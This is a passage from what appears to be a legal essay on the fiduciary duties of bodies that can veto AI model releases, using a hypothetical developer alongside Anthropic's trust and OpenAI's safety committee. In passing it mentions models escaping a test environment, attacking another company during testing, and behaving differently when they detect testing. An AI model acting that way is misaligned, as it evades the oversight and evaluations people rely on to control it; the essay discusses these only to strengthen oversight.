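| "The board may not release the model without the safety body's prior written consent." | Wide if a court follows *A v C*, but uncertain in Delaware | Probably |
| "The safety body must consent if the company has followed its safety framework and a reasonable, well-informed board could approve the release." | Narrow | No |
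| "The safety body decides for itself whether the release is wise, and may refuse even if the company has followed its safety framework." | Wide | Yes |
| "The safety body may not unreasonably refuse consent." | Wide, but a court can examine the reasons | Probably |
| "The safety body may refuse consent in its absolute discretion." | Wide, and possibly a personal power | Yes |

The first version is Tarnbrook's actual clause. Its members have a good argument for the wide role, especially because the clause covers only the riskiest models, much as the Bermuda deeds covered only the most important decisions. But they would have to make that argument a few weeks before a competitor's launch, to a Delaware judge who is free to reject it.

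A founder might grant "absolute discretion" to secure a wide role for the veto holder, but Macfarlanes warns that there may be nothing anyone can do if the holder misuses such a power. The phrase does not settle whether a power is fiduciary, since the Bermuda deeds used it for one of the protectors' fiduciary powers. A founder who uses it should also state that the members act as fiduciaries.

Founders who prefer the narrow role need to specify which version of the framework applies. If the clause refers only to "its safety framework", the board could raise the threshold from 5% to 10% and ask for consent the next day. A better standard would be the version in force when the company began training the model, plus any later changes that made it stricter.

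## What the veto holder must do before it consents or refuses

If Tarnbrook's five members are fiduciaries and may judge the release on its merits, they must still reach their decision properly. A member who votes no after skimming one page of test results may be in breach of duty even if the model is dangerous. If an attack follows the release, a member who studied the evidence before voting yes may still have done nothing wrong.

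The Privy Council gave protectors little guidance on the process for deciding whether to consent. Macfarlanes says it is still unclear how a protector should work out which decisions it can accept when several would be reasonable. Lawyers have to borrow most of the details from cases about trustees and company directors.

### Monitoring the developer or waiting for a request

Under Tarnbrook's clause, the members have a decision to make only when the board wants to release a model. The best-known American cases on whether a protector must keep watch before it has a decision to make come from Missouri.

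A car accident left Robert McLean quadriplegic, and the large sum he received went into a trust. J. Michael Ponder, his lawyer in the related product-liability case, became the trust's protector, with power to remove and appoint trustees, according to Quimbee's *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust u/a/d March 31, 1999*. A later trustee sued the earlier ones for mismanaging the money and sued Ponder for failing to monitor and stop them, allegedly because he had a business relationship with them, as Estate Administration's *Section 23.8 Trust Protectors* (2014) recounts.

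In *McLean v. Davis* (2009), the Missouri Court of Appeals let the claim against Ponder, the trust protector, go ahead. The state's statute did not define a protector's duties, so the court turned to the trust deed. According to Huber, the deed called the protector a fiduciary, excused him for actions taken in good faith and let him remove the trustee. The court held that this wording gave him a duty, but it did not settle what the duty required. The trial judge later ruled for Ponder without sending the case to the jury, and the Court of Appeals upheld that result in 2013. The deed let Ponder remove the trustees but did not oblige him to supervise them.

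Lawyers often cite the 2009 decision as a warning to protectors, but protectors should find its outcome reassuring. The Uniform Directed Trust Act also favors Ponder, because under it a trust director has no duty to monitor a trustee unless the deed provides otherwise. Macfarlanes expects somewhat more of a protector who can remove trustees, because she needs to know how they are running the trust to consider using that power. A sensible middle position is that she need not audit the trustees but may not ignore a warning she receives.

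Company directors have a stricter duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court allowed the suit because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are directors of the Foundation, so they would be unwise to rely on the Missouri result.

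The LTBT's trustees probably should not wait to be asked either. Their main power is to elect and remove directors, and nobody is likely to ask them to remove one. They can use that power sensibly only if they already know how the directors are doing. Anthropic (2026) also described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" in its press release on Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, although a press release does not create a legal duty.

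Tarnbrook's members have a better argument for waiting, since the clause gives them one task and the board starts it. But the company scores its own models, so if its engineers score a dangerous model just below the level that requires consent, the members will never hear about it. The founders should therefore require the company to send the members the score and underlying results for every large model, and require the members to check that the score is plausible, which is much less work than supervising the company.

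### Getting the facts

Once a request arrives, the members have to inform themselves. The standard warning in Delaware is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. They had not read the merger agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price. Although the price was well above the stock's market price, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent.

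In a trust, the uniform act requires the trustee to give a trust director the information that reasonably relates to both of their jobs. No general rule of company law gives an outside panel the same right, and Tarnbrook's certificate does not address the point. The members have some leverage, because the company cannot release the model until they agree. They can tell the board they will not vote until they have seen the attack logs. OpenAI's committee has delayed models in much the same way, by asking for more information before its final review. A body that has only a right to halt has less leverage, because the company can release the model while the body waits for an answer.

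#### The LTBT's right to information

As Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the LTBT's agreement with Anthropic lets the trust request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to its purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the trust.

Suppose Tarnbrook's members had the same terms and made four requests:

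- They ask for the full logs of the simulated attacks. Neither of the stated grounds lets Tarnbrook refuse.
- They ask for the logs of customers who tried the model early. Tarnbrook could call these confidential, though they may be the best evidence of how people get around the safeguards. Removing the customers' names might solve the problem, but the terms as described do not require the company to offer that.
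- They ask for a new round of tests that would cost $2 million and take two weeks. The word "resources" seems to cover this. The cost is small beside a possible $50 billion of damage, so Tarnbrook could hardly argue that it manifestly exceeds the benefit.
- They ask for emails in which engineers objected to the release. Customer confidentiality and expense are poor reasons to refuse, but Morley and colleagues give them only as examples, and a company might have another ground, such as protecting legal advice.

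On paper, the trustees can get most of what they need for an informed decision. The high bar for refusing a request on grounds of expense is especially useful. But the right depends on a request, and the trustees cannot ask about a problem they have never heard of. The trust's separate right to advance notice covers only certain board actions, so it would not cover a worrying result in a laboratory. If an Anthropic model attacked another company during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the trustees could demand the records once they knew, but nothing in the terms that Morley and colleagues describe obliges the company to tell them without being asked.

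Trustees may also need commercial facts that the public cannot see. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it filed with its registration statement in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that the targets are among the withheld details. The trust's purpose includes profit, so a trustee deciding whether to approve a Risk Report would want to know whether a three-month delay would make the company miss a revenue target, and whether the managers who recommend approval are worried about that.

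A founder could fix the main weakness by requiring the company to volunteer anything that a reasonable member of the safety body would want to know before voting, including failed tests and staff objections. The company would also have to answer the body's questions within a fixed number of days.

### Relevant and irrelevant considerations

Trustees must consider what is relevant to a decision and disregard what is not. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *Pitt v Holt* (2013). Mrs Pitt managed the affairs of her husband, who had suffered head injuries in a road accident. On professional advice, she put his compensation into a trust. Nobody noticed that the trust would trigger a large inheritance tax bill, which slightly different terms would have avoided.

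The court held that overlooking something relevant makes a decision open to challenge only if the failure is a breach of duty. Mrs Pitt was not in breach because she had sought and followed advice from people who appeared competent. The court still set the trust aside under the separate rules on mistake. It also distinguished decisions outside a fiduciary's powers, which have no effect, from carelessly made decisions within those powers, which stand unless a court sets them aside.

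The rule treats careful people fairly, and it does not require Tarnbrook's members to predict correctly whether an attack will happen. But it can leave a safety body bound by a consent it gave without knowing about a serious danger. Suppose the company's staff forget to pass on a test in which the model got into a water utility's controls. The members ask sensible questions, hear nothing about the test and consent. They have committed no breach, so under *Pitt v Holt* their consent would probably stand, even though they would have refused had they known. A court might undo consent that the company had obtained by deceit, but deceit is hard to prove and doing so takes time. The certificate should provide that consent lapses if the company failed to disclose a material test result, whether or not anyone was at fault. Even this would come too late if Tarnbrook had already published the model's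 weights.

Which considerations are relevant depends on the purpose of the veto. For almost any purpose, the members should consider how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, whether a competitor's model would cause it anyway, and what the public would lose by waiting. A member's dislike of the chief executive and the vote's effect on the member's own reputation are never relevant.

### Skill, and reliance on other people's work

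Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee with special skills must use them, and so must a trustee who was appointed because they claimed to have them. Under England's Trustee Act 2000, the standard of care similarly depends on any special knowledge a trustee has or "holds himself out as having". Samuel is an accountant, so Ruth's grandchildren could expect him to notice discrepancies in the restaurant's accounts, but not a fire risk in its kitchen.

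Safety bodies tend to advertise their expertise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the LTBT's trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Because investors and the public have read this, a court might expect the trustees as a group to include or hire someone who can judge whether a model can write malware, though nobody would expect Bernanke to do so himself. The trustees could answer that the company wrote the description, but that answer would be stronger from a trustee who had asked the company to correct it.

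The law gives fiduciaries broad protection when they rely on others. Under the uniform act, a trust director who relies on information from the trustee is not liable for a resulting breach unless the reliance amounts to wilful misconduct. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors, including those on board committees, who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's competence. OpenAI's committee members can use this protection, but Tarnbrook's members might not be able to because they are not directors.

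These rules work poorly for a safety body because its information comes from the party that wants its consent. A family trustee normally gains nothing if Samuel approves a payment, whereas the managers who wrote Tarnbrook's test report may have bonuses that depend on the launch. The members should start with the company's evaluations, since nobody else could produce them as quickly, and then question them as they would a reference supplied by a job applicant.

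They can do much of this without being engineers. At Tarnbrook, 3% of simulated attacks got past the safeguards, below the company's 5% threshold for release. They should first ask how many attacks there were. If there were 200, six succeeded, and the usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 1% and 6%, so the model may well be over the threshold. If there were 2,000 and 60 succeeded, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4%.

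A member might also ask how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The company's figure could be accurate and still mislead a part-time member. She should also ask which dangers the tests left out, and whether the model behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested.

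Outside experts help most when the members choose them, set the question and can speak to them without the company present. An expert whom Tarnbrook hired for its own launch is still useful, but the members should know who paid her and what her contract let her examine. As fiduciaries, the members may take advice but generally may not let someone else make the decision, so a resolution to "consent if the evaluators are satisfied" would be a breach unless the certificate allowed it.

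### Using the veto for its proper purpose

A fiduciary may use a power only for the purpose for which it was given. This is called the proper purpose rule, and a fiduciary can break it while honestly believing that they are doing good.

In *Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), the directors of a British energy company thought two investors with about 39% of its shares were preparing a raid. The company's articles let the directors ask shareholders who had interests in their shares, and suspend the votes of anyone who did not answer properly. The directors asked, found the answers inadequate and suspended both investors' votes shortly before the annual meeting, where the investors could have defeated several of the board's resolutions. The UK Supreme Court held that this was an abuse of power, even though the articles permitted the suspension and the directors believed they were protecting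 the company. The power existed mainly to obtain information, and the directors had used it to win a vote.

In *Grand View v Wong* (2022), the trustee of a Bermudian family trust had the power to add and exclude beneficiaries. It excluded the whole family, added a purpose trust and transferred more than $500 million to it. The wording of the power was broad enough to allow this, but the Privy Council held the transaction void because the power's purpose was to further the family's interests. Macfarlanes takes the case to show that courts identify a power's purpose from objective evidence of what the settlor intended when creating it.

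A Delaware court that took the same approach to Tarnbrook would look at the certificate and the circumstances in which the founders adopted it. The clause applies only to models above a set risk level, and the company's stated benefit is safe AI, so the purpose of the veto must be to prevent releases that are too dangerous. A founder who said years later that she had always meant the veto to keep the company small could not change that purpose. Delaware has its own version of the rule for directors. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), its Supreme Court stopped managers who had lawfully moved the date of an annual meeting to obstruct their opponents.

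#### Blocking one thing to obtain another

A veto holder may be tempted to trade its consent for concessions on other matters. In a passage of *A v C* that Macfarlanes quotes, the Privy Council warned that the proper purpose duty stops protectors from using a veto to "cajole the trustees into accepting their views" on matters that do not need their consent. If Samuel thought the trust company's fees were too high, he could complain about them, but he could not withhold consent to the restaurant money until the company cut them.

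Suppose Tarnbrook is lobbying against a state bill that would require independent safety audits. The members think, perhaps rightly, that the bill would do more for public safety than anything they could do about one model. They believe the new model is safe enough to release, but they tell the board they will refuse consent until the lobbying stops. This is improper because the lobbying doesn't affect how dangerous the model is, and the founders gave the members a veto only over releases.

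The members may attach many kinds of conditions to their consent. They may refuse until the engineers fix the weakness that exposes water utilities, or until Tarnbrook agrees to restrict the model to vetted security firms. They can probably also insist that Tarnbrook hire more people to watch for misuse, if the release would be unsafe without them. A useful test is whether meeting the condition would make this release safer. If the members would be just as worried about the model after the company met the condition, they are using the veto for some other purpose.

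A refusal is harder to judge when the motives behind it are mixed. Suppose two members would consent, two refuse because of the risk to utilities, and the fifth thinks the model is safe but votes no because of the lobbying. Consent needs three votes, so his improper reason decides the outcome. In *Eclairs*, Lord Sumption suggested asking whether the decision would have been the same without the improper purpose. This refusal would fail that test, but it would pass if the fifth member had also thought the model too dangerous. Only one other judge endorsed the suggestion, and the majority left the point open.

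Founders who want a safety body to be able to bargain with its veto can write it a broader purpose. If they couldn't, I would be tempted by the objection that a rule against bargaining wastes the body's best way to influence the company, since it has few others. OpenAI's arrangement may be an example of a broader purpose. Its committee has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security generally, so it could probably hold back a model until the company repaired the test environment from which other models had escaped. With a broader purpose, however, the board can no longer tell what a release depends on. Every launch becomes an occasion to renegotiate the company's other policies, and a board that expects this has more reason to get rid of the veto.

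### Open minds and deadlines

Members are allowed to hold strong opinions before a request arrives, and founders are unlikely to choose people who have none. They may also adopt a general policy, such as refusing any model whose safeguards fail more than 1% of the time. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords explained that English public law lets officials adopt general policies if they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A member goes too far if she promises a campaign group that she will always vote no, or promises the chief executive that she will vote yes.

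Consenting automatically is just as much a failure of duty. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees of an English family trust signed whatever the settlor put in front of them, without reading it or realising that they had a choice. The judge set the documents aside because the trustees had not actually decided anything.

Tarnbrook's board asked for an answer within ten days, but nothing in the certificate lets it set a deadline. The members have a reasonable time to decide, which depends on how complicated the evidence is and how quickly the company answers questions. Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or Governor* (2026) reports the Privy Council's observation that a well-informed protector is unlikely to cause significant delay. A practical way to limit delay is to involve the members when testing begins, so that the request does not surprise them.

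Members may not let the deadline pass without responding. A member who stays silent to avoid offending anyone blocks the release without giving a reason, and she fails to exercise the judgment the founders entrusted to her. The certificate could give members 30 days to consent, refuse or list the information they still need, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime.

### What to write down

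Trustees traditionally do not have to explain their discretionary decisions to beneficiaries. A safety body should still record its reasons when it votes, because an explanation written after a lawsuit begins will look like an excuse. It should also give the board its main reasons for a refusal, because protectors and trustees have to look for common ground and the engineers need to know what to fix.

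A sufficient record need not be long. Tarnbrook's might read:

> All five members attended. We read the full test report, 40 attack transcripts that we selected ourselves and a memo from an engineer we hired. We asked the company how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a water utility's controls, but it had not measured this. It withheld customers' logs as confidential, and we asked for copies without names. We considered full release, a three-month delay and release to vetted security firms only. Three members refuse consent to full release because a persistent attacker would probably succeed. Two would consent because a competitor's model will soon offer attackers similar help. All five would consent to release to vetted firms. We will meet again within a week of receiving new results.

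The members should record in the minutes the evidence they considered, what was missing from it, and the reasons of both the majority and the minority. They should attach the documents they relied on, in the versions they saw, because the company may later revise its report. A confidential annex should hold any details that would help an attacker.

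## Conflicts of interest

A member who stands to gain from a vote can breach their duty even if they prepare carefully and document their decision. For example, one of Tarnbrook's five members might read every attack transcript, question the engineers closely and record her reasons, but still be in breach because her husband holds $2 million in the company's stock options.

### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

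The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from acting where her own interest, or a duty she owes somebody else, could realistically conflict with her fiduciary duty. The no-profit rule bars her from keeping a gain she made through her position. If a Tarnbrook member learned from confidential papers which security firm would get the model early and bought shares in it, she would break the no-profit rule even if she voted impartially.

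Neither rule requires proof of bad faith, or even of harm. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of Romford market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court still made him hold it for the child. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had gained while representing the trust to buy control of a company in which the trust held shares. They acted honestly, and the trust also made money. The House of Lords nevertheless made them give up their own profit, by three votes to two, but allowed them generous payment for their work.

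Conflict-of-interest rules are strict because a court can seldom tell what a fiduciary would have decided without the conflicting interest, and the fiduciary may not know either. The problem is worse for a safety body, whose vote may depend on a guess about the chance of an attack. A member with stock options in the developer could favor a low estimate without noticing, and nobody could prove it afterwards.

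The terms of a trust, a court, or the beneficiaries can permit a conflict, though the beneficiaries must know all the important facts when they consent. Otherwise, under section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary can generally undo a transaction affected by the trustee's conflict, even if it was fair. A settlor who knowingly appoints someone with a conflict may also have implicitly accepted it. If Ruth knew that Samuel did the bakery's accounts as well as her own, a court would probably not disqualify him for that.

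Informed consent is harder to obtain for a safety body. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to give it, and Tarnbrook's board cannot give it on the public's behalf because the members are supposed to check the board. A court could approve a conflicted decision, but rarely within ten days. The founders therefore have to decide beforehand which conflicts they will accept.

Company law is more lenient than trust law. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects many deals in which a director has an interest, if disinterested directors who know the facts approve them. Under Section 365(c), owning stock in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict when she balances the three interests, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. That makes sense for directors, who are supposed to care about the stockholders' money, but Tarnbrook's founders should apply the trustee's stricter rule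 to the safety body.

### The conflicts a safety body faces

#### Shares and pay

According to Anthropic, the LTBT's trustees hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The trust itself also gains nothing from a higher share price.

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts it at 26% of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more stock, that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Because these holdings belong to the Foundation and not its directors, no member of the safety committee could remove the conflict by stepping aside. OpenAI addresses the conflict with a rule that the committee must disregard stockholders' financial interests, but compliance with that rule is harder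 to check than whether a trustee owns shares.

Anthropic's listing creates a small problem for a "no equity" rule. Once index funds buy the stock, almost anyone with a pension may own a little of it. US government ethics rules exempt diversified funds, and a safety body could do the same. If a member has $100,000 in a fund that holds 2% of its assets in the developer's stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $200, while a former employee with $5 million of the stock would lose $500,000.

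#### Past and future jobs

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. A former employee knows what to ask and whom to believe. He may also be lenient with old colleagues, but the law would not usually treat friendship alone as a disqualifying conflict if he has no remaining financial tie to the company.

A future job is more troubling because the member may still be hoping for it when he votes. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the LTBT in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that he planned to move to Stanford University that summer. Instead, he left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to the company's president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

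No public evidence shows that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But a trustee who is discussing a job has a personal reason to please the people he oversees, and the public does not know when those discussions began or whether he stood aside during them. His change of plans also shows that asking candidates about their intentions is not enough. A member should have to report any job approach from the developer immediately and stop voting until he has turned it down.

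#### Rivals, employers, funders and governments

These ties can push a member towards refusal as well as consent. A member who advises Tarnbrook's competitor for a fee has a reason to delay the model. A member who works for a think tank may worry about displeasing its largest donor, whether that donor favours refusal or consent.

Two of the five original trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) resigned because of their roles at other organizations. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He could hardly have overseen Anthropic while working for a government body that evaluated models like Anthropic's.

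Christiano handled a similar conflict differently in 2026, keeping his post as a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor while joining the OpenAI committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses much of the expertise that he brings to OpenAI's committee. The announcement does not mention any recusal from committee work, though he might have to discuss how OpenAI should respond to the agency that employs him.

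Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the LTBT in October 2026. He had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped it get access to models including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Less than three weeks before his appointment, Harvard announced that he was giving up that role, but he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. This conflict seems minor for the LTBT because Harvard has little at stake in any one model release. It matters more at Harvard, where he should probably stay out of choices between Claude and its competitors.

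A large gift from Anthropic to Harvard would be a more serious conflict. In *In re Oracle* (2003), a Delaware judge refused to treat two Stanford professors as independent investigators of Oracle's directors, partly because some of those directors had given or might give money to Stanford.

Kahn notes that Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology earlier in 2026, and Anthropic is challenging that in court. A trustee who does secret government work could know something relevant to a decision and have a duty not to tell the other trustees. The trustee may then have to stand aside without being able to explain why.

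#### Seats on both boards

OpenAI's 2025 terms require the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. All the other Foundation directors at the time also sat on the company's board, which OpenAI said would avoid "fragmented governance". They included Sam Altman, the chief executive whom both boards oversee.

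Christiano became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, but OpenAI did not remove anyone from the company's board. It had meanwhile appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, so the number of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board rose from seven of eight to nine of eleven. Everyone on the safety committee except Kolter and Christiano therefore sits on the board of the company whose models the committee can stop.

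The conflict would be slight if the Foundation owned the whole company, but other investors and employees held 74% of it when the restructuring closed. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of both a parent company and its subsidiary used the subsidiary's information to prepare a report for the parent, in which they concluded that buying out the other stockholders would be a good investment at up to $24 a share. They did not show the report to the subsidiary's outside directors, who approved a price of $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on both boards owe undiluted loyalty to each company. An OpenAI director who learns at a company meeting that a launch is in trouble faces the same conflict when the committee asks what she knows.

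OpenAI's best argument for the overlap is that people who sit on both boards are well informed. But Kolter and Christiano can learn much the same things by attending the company's board meetings as observers, without owing a duty to its stockholders. This weakens the case for having the other nine directors sit on both boards.

Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince are also tied to OpenAI through the companies they run, which use its products enough for its website to profile them. The 2025 terms require a majority of the company's board to be independent, but let that board decide which outside relationships compromise independence.

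Anthropic keeps the LTBT separate from its board, and in October 2026 no trustee sat on the board. However, KSL reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

#### Strong opinions about AI

Suppose a Tarnbrook member has argued for years that nobody should release models this powerful without a government licence. She gains nothing from a refusal and serves nobody except the public. Her view may be mistaken, but it concerns how to achieve the purpose of the veto, so it does not divide her loyalty. The proper objection is that she may be biased and no longer willing to consider evidence that the model is safe.

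In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), an American appeals court let the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission help write rules on children's advertising even though he had publicly attacked such advertising. It said he had to step aside only if he had an "unalterably closed mind". Courts are stricter when an official decides a particular company's case. By analogy, Tarnbrook's member can keep her general views on licensing, but should not announce that this model is unsafe before she has seen the results.

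A member's opinion raises a question of loyalty when she answers to someone else for her vote. If a campaign group pays her salary and would dismiss her for consenting, she has a financial interest in refusing and a second employer to satisfy.

Founders should be wary of excluding people for bias alone, because accusations of bias will mostly be aimed at sceptics. Stubbs has said that AI "transformed" his research, and few people would call that bias. Cuéllar co-led a study that informed California's AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed. Without members like these, a safety body would consist largely of people who had never thought hard about AI.

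### How a recusal can decide the vote

Two of Tarnbrook's members have conflicts. One is married to the man with the stock options, and the other advises the competitor. Both leave the room and take no part in the discussion. The remaining three vote two to one for consent.

Tarnbrook's certificate requires three votes, so consent fails. If it required a majority of those remaining, the same vote would release the model.

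Under Tarnbrook's rule, standing aside has the same effect as voting no. When the competitor's adviser properly stands aside, he therefore helps the competitor, which wants the launch delayed. If both members had stayed and voted in their own interests, the other member would have voted yes and the adviser no, and consent would have passed three to two.

Recusals can make approval much less likely if the number of votes required stays the same. Suppose a five-member body needs three votes to approve a release, and each member independently has a 60% chance of voting in favour. If all five vote, the chance of approval is about 68%. If two recuse themselves, all three remaining members must agree, and the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

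| Voting rule | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| All five vote, and consent needs three votes | 68% |
| Two stand aside, and consent still needs three votes | 22% |
| Two stand aside, and consent needs a majority of the other three | 65% |
| Two stand aside, and the body needs three votes to halt a release | 94% |

The last row applies to a body with a right to halt, where a member's absence helps the company. Real members read the same evidence and influence one another, so the differences would probably be smaller, but they would be in the same direction.

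Requiring a majority of the remaining members keeps the chance close to its original level, but lets two people approve a dangerous model. It also gives the company a reason to create conflicts. Tarnbrook could offer its firmest critic a job, and he would miss the vote while considering it, even if he later refused. Under the three-vote rule, a competitor could block the model by offering consulting work to three members.

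Tarnbrook's founders should keep the three-vote requirement and name two alternates, who would read the papers from the start and vote when a member stands aside. If there were still too few people without conflicts, the model would stay unreleased until another could take part. The judicial "rule of necessity" lets a judge with a conflict hear a case when nobody else can, but a safety body has less need of such a rule because it can find another expert.

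Anthropic's charter in early October 2026, according to loops, let the chief executive cast a tie-breaking vote only if he had no conflict of interest in the matter. With the board evenly split, a dispute over what counted as a conflict could have decided whether a release went ahead.

### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, and it lets every expert take part. But it does not remove the interest, and it can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is probably enough for opinions and small ties, as long as somebody can act on what a member discloses.

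Recusal suits a conflict that affects only a few decisions. When a member recuses herself, the body loses her knowledge as well as her vote, and a member with a tie to a competitor may best understand what its model can do. She could answer the other members' factual questions in writing before they deliberate. If a member would have to recuse herself from most release decisions, she should resign, as Matheny and Christiano did.

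Selling the shares removes a financial interest completely, but it is expensive for former employees, who often have the most relevant experience. Someone who sold $10 million of stock that had cost her almost nothing could owe more than $3 million in federal and California tax. US officials who have to sell can postpone the federal tax, but members of a private safety body cannot. Shares in an unlisted company may also be impossible to sell at short notice. A founder could allow a new member six months to sell and have her stand aside until then.

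A waiting period would deal with cases like Cuéllar's. The developer might agree not to hire any member for two years after she leaves the safety body. This would make recruitment harder, because two years is a long time in AI and the best candidates have few other employers who do the same work. California also generally refuses to enforce agreements that keep people out of a job. Putting the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation may be safer than asking each member to sign one, but a court might object to that too. A one-year wait would deter most informal bargains and put off fewer candidates.

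The pool of experts is so small that Christiano has served on the safety bodies of two competing developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a body with independent members who know less about the technology. The four LTBT trustees in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and unlike Christiano, none had made a career in AI safety research.

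Paying members independently of Tarnbrook would ease that shortage. Tarnbrook could put several years of salaries into a fund it could not reduce or withhold. Five full-time members at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, less than one day's expected sales of the new model. Full-time members would not need outside employers, which would remove many of the conflicts with universities, think tanks and governments. They would depend more on the salary, though, so each should serve a single fixed term and never have to seek reappointment.

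## Who can sue and how closely courts look

Suppose the Tarnbrook member whose husband holds $2 million in stock options stays in the room and casts the deciding vote for release. She has breached her duty, but the breach has no consequences unless somebody sues. Tarnbrook might be able to sue her, but it has little reason to, because it got the vote it wanted. The manager of a small water utility would gladly sue, but he probably lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Who has standing depends mostly on the legal form the founders chose.

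### Standing in a trust, a charity and a company

As beneficiaries, Ruth's grandchildren can sue the trust company and Samuel. A purpose trust has an enforcer instead of beneficiaries. If the deed doesn't name one, the Uniform Trust Code lets a court appoint one. Bermuda's statute lets the court hear anyone it thinks has a sufficient interest, and the Attorney General can apply if nobody else is able and willing. A water utility might persuade a Bermudian judge that it had a sufficient interest in a trust for AI safety. Suing would be harder in Delaware, where enforcement normally falls to whoever the trust agreement names.

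The state attorney general usually enforces a charity's duties, but has many other cases and may prefer a settlement to a trial. Settling worked fairly well at OpenAI, because the negotiations produced written powers for the safety committee that a court might never have ordered. Courts also let a few private people sue, such as a charity's own trustees and people with a "special interest" in it, like the residents of a charitable home. Donors traditionally could not sue once they had given the money, though some states have relaxed that rule.

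#### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. An Oakland jury heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026, it took less than two hours to answer the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors found that he had missed the three-year limit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed both claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon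 Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The verdict did not decide who has standing. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the jury avoided the question of whether donors to nonprofit AI labs may challenge a conversion to a for-profit company. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes a ruling on a time limit as "a statement about timing, not purpose", so the verdict also left open whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

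The case also suggests that donors may be unreliable enforcers. OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business, though the jurors never ruled on that defence. According to The Next Web, if Musk had won and a court had unwound the restructuring, it would have been uncertain whether anyone could enforce the safety conditions that California's attorney general had obtained.

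#### Stockholders, and people with no stock

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders of a PBC can sue over the directors' balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. Tarnbrook is unlisted and worth $20 billion, so its stockholders would need about $400 million of stock. Before Anthropic listed, KSL reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. The listing made it much easier to sue by lowering the minimum to $2 million. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed or plan to do so soon.

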